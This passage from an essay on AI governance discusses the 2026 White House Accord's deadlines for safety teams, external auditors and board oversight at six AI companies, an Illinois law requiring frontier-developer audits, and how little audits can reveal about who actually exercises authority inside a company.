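Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The commitments include internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The White House published the first deadlines for them in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

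By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan notes that these voluntary pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then publish no findings for years.

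The deadline may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic describes the Accord as a pledge to work with external "auditors or evaluators", and both companies might count the evaluators they already have. The deadline could matter more at SpaceX, because xAI's safety team was so small in 2025. An auditor there would at least have to ask who is responsible for what.

The White House was also considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Illinois already has a law, signed by its governor in July 2026, that will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

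A legal duty to be audited answers part of Gyges's objection, because a company that dislikes one year's findings will still need an audit the next year. But the company may still be able to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

Audits of this kind usually check whether a company followed its own rules, so they test formal authority better than exercised authority. An auditor at Anthropic could confirm that both Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved every risk report. The auditor would have to read the earlier drafts, or ask the officer, to learn whether he ever wanted to refuse.
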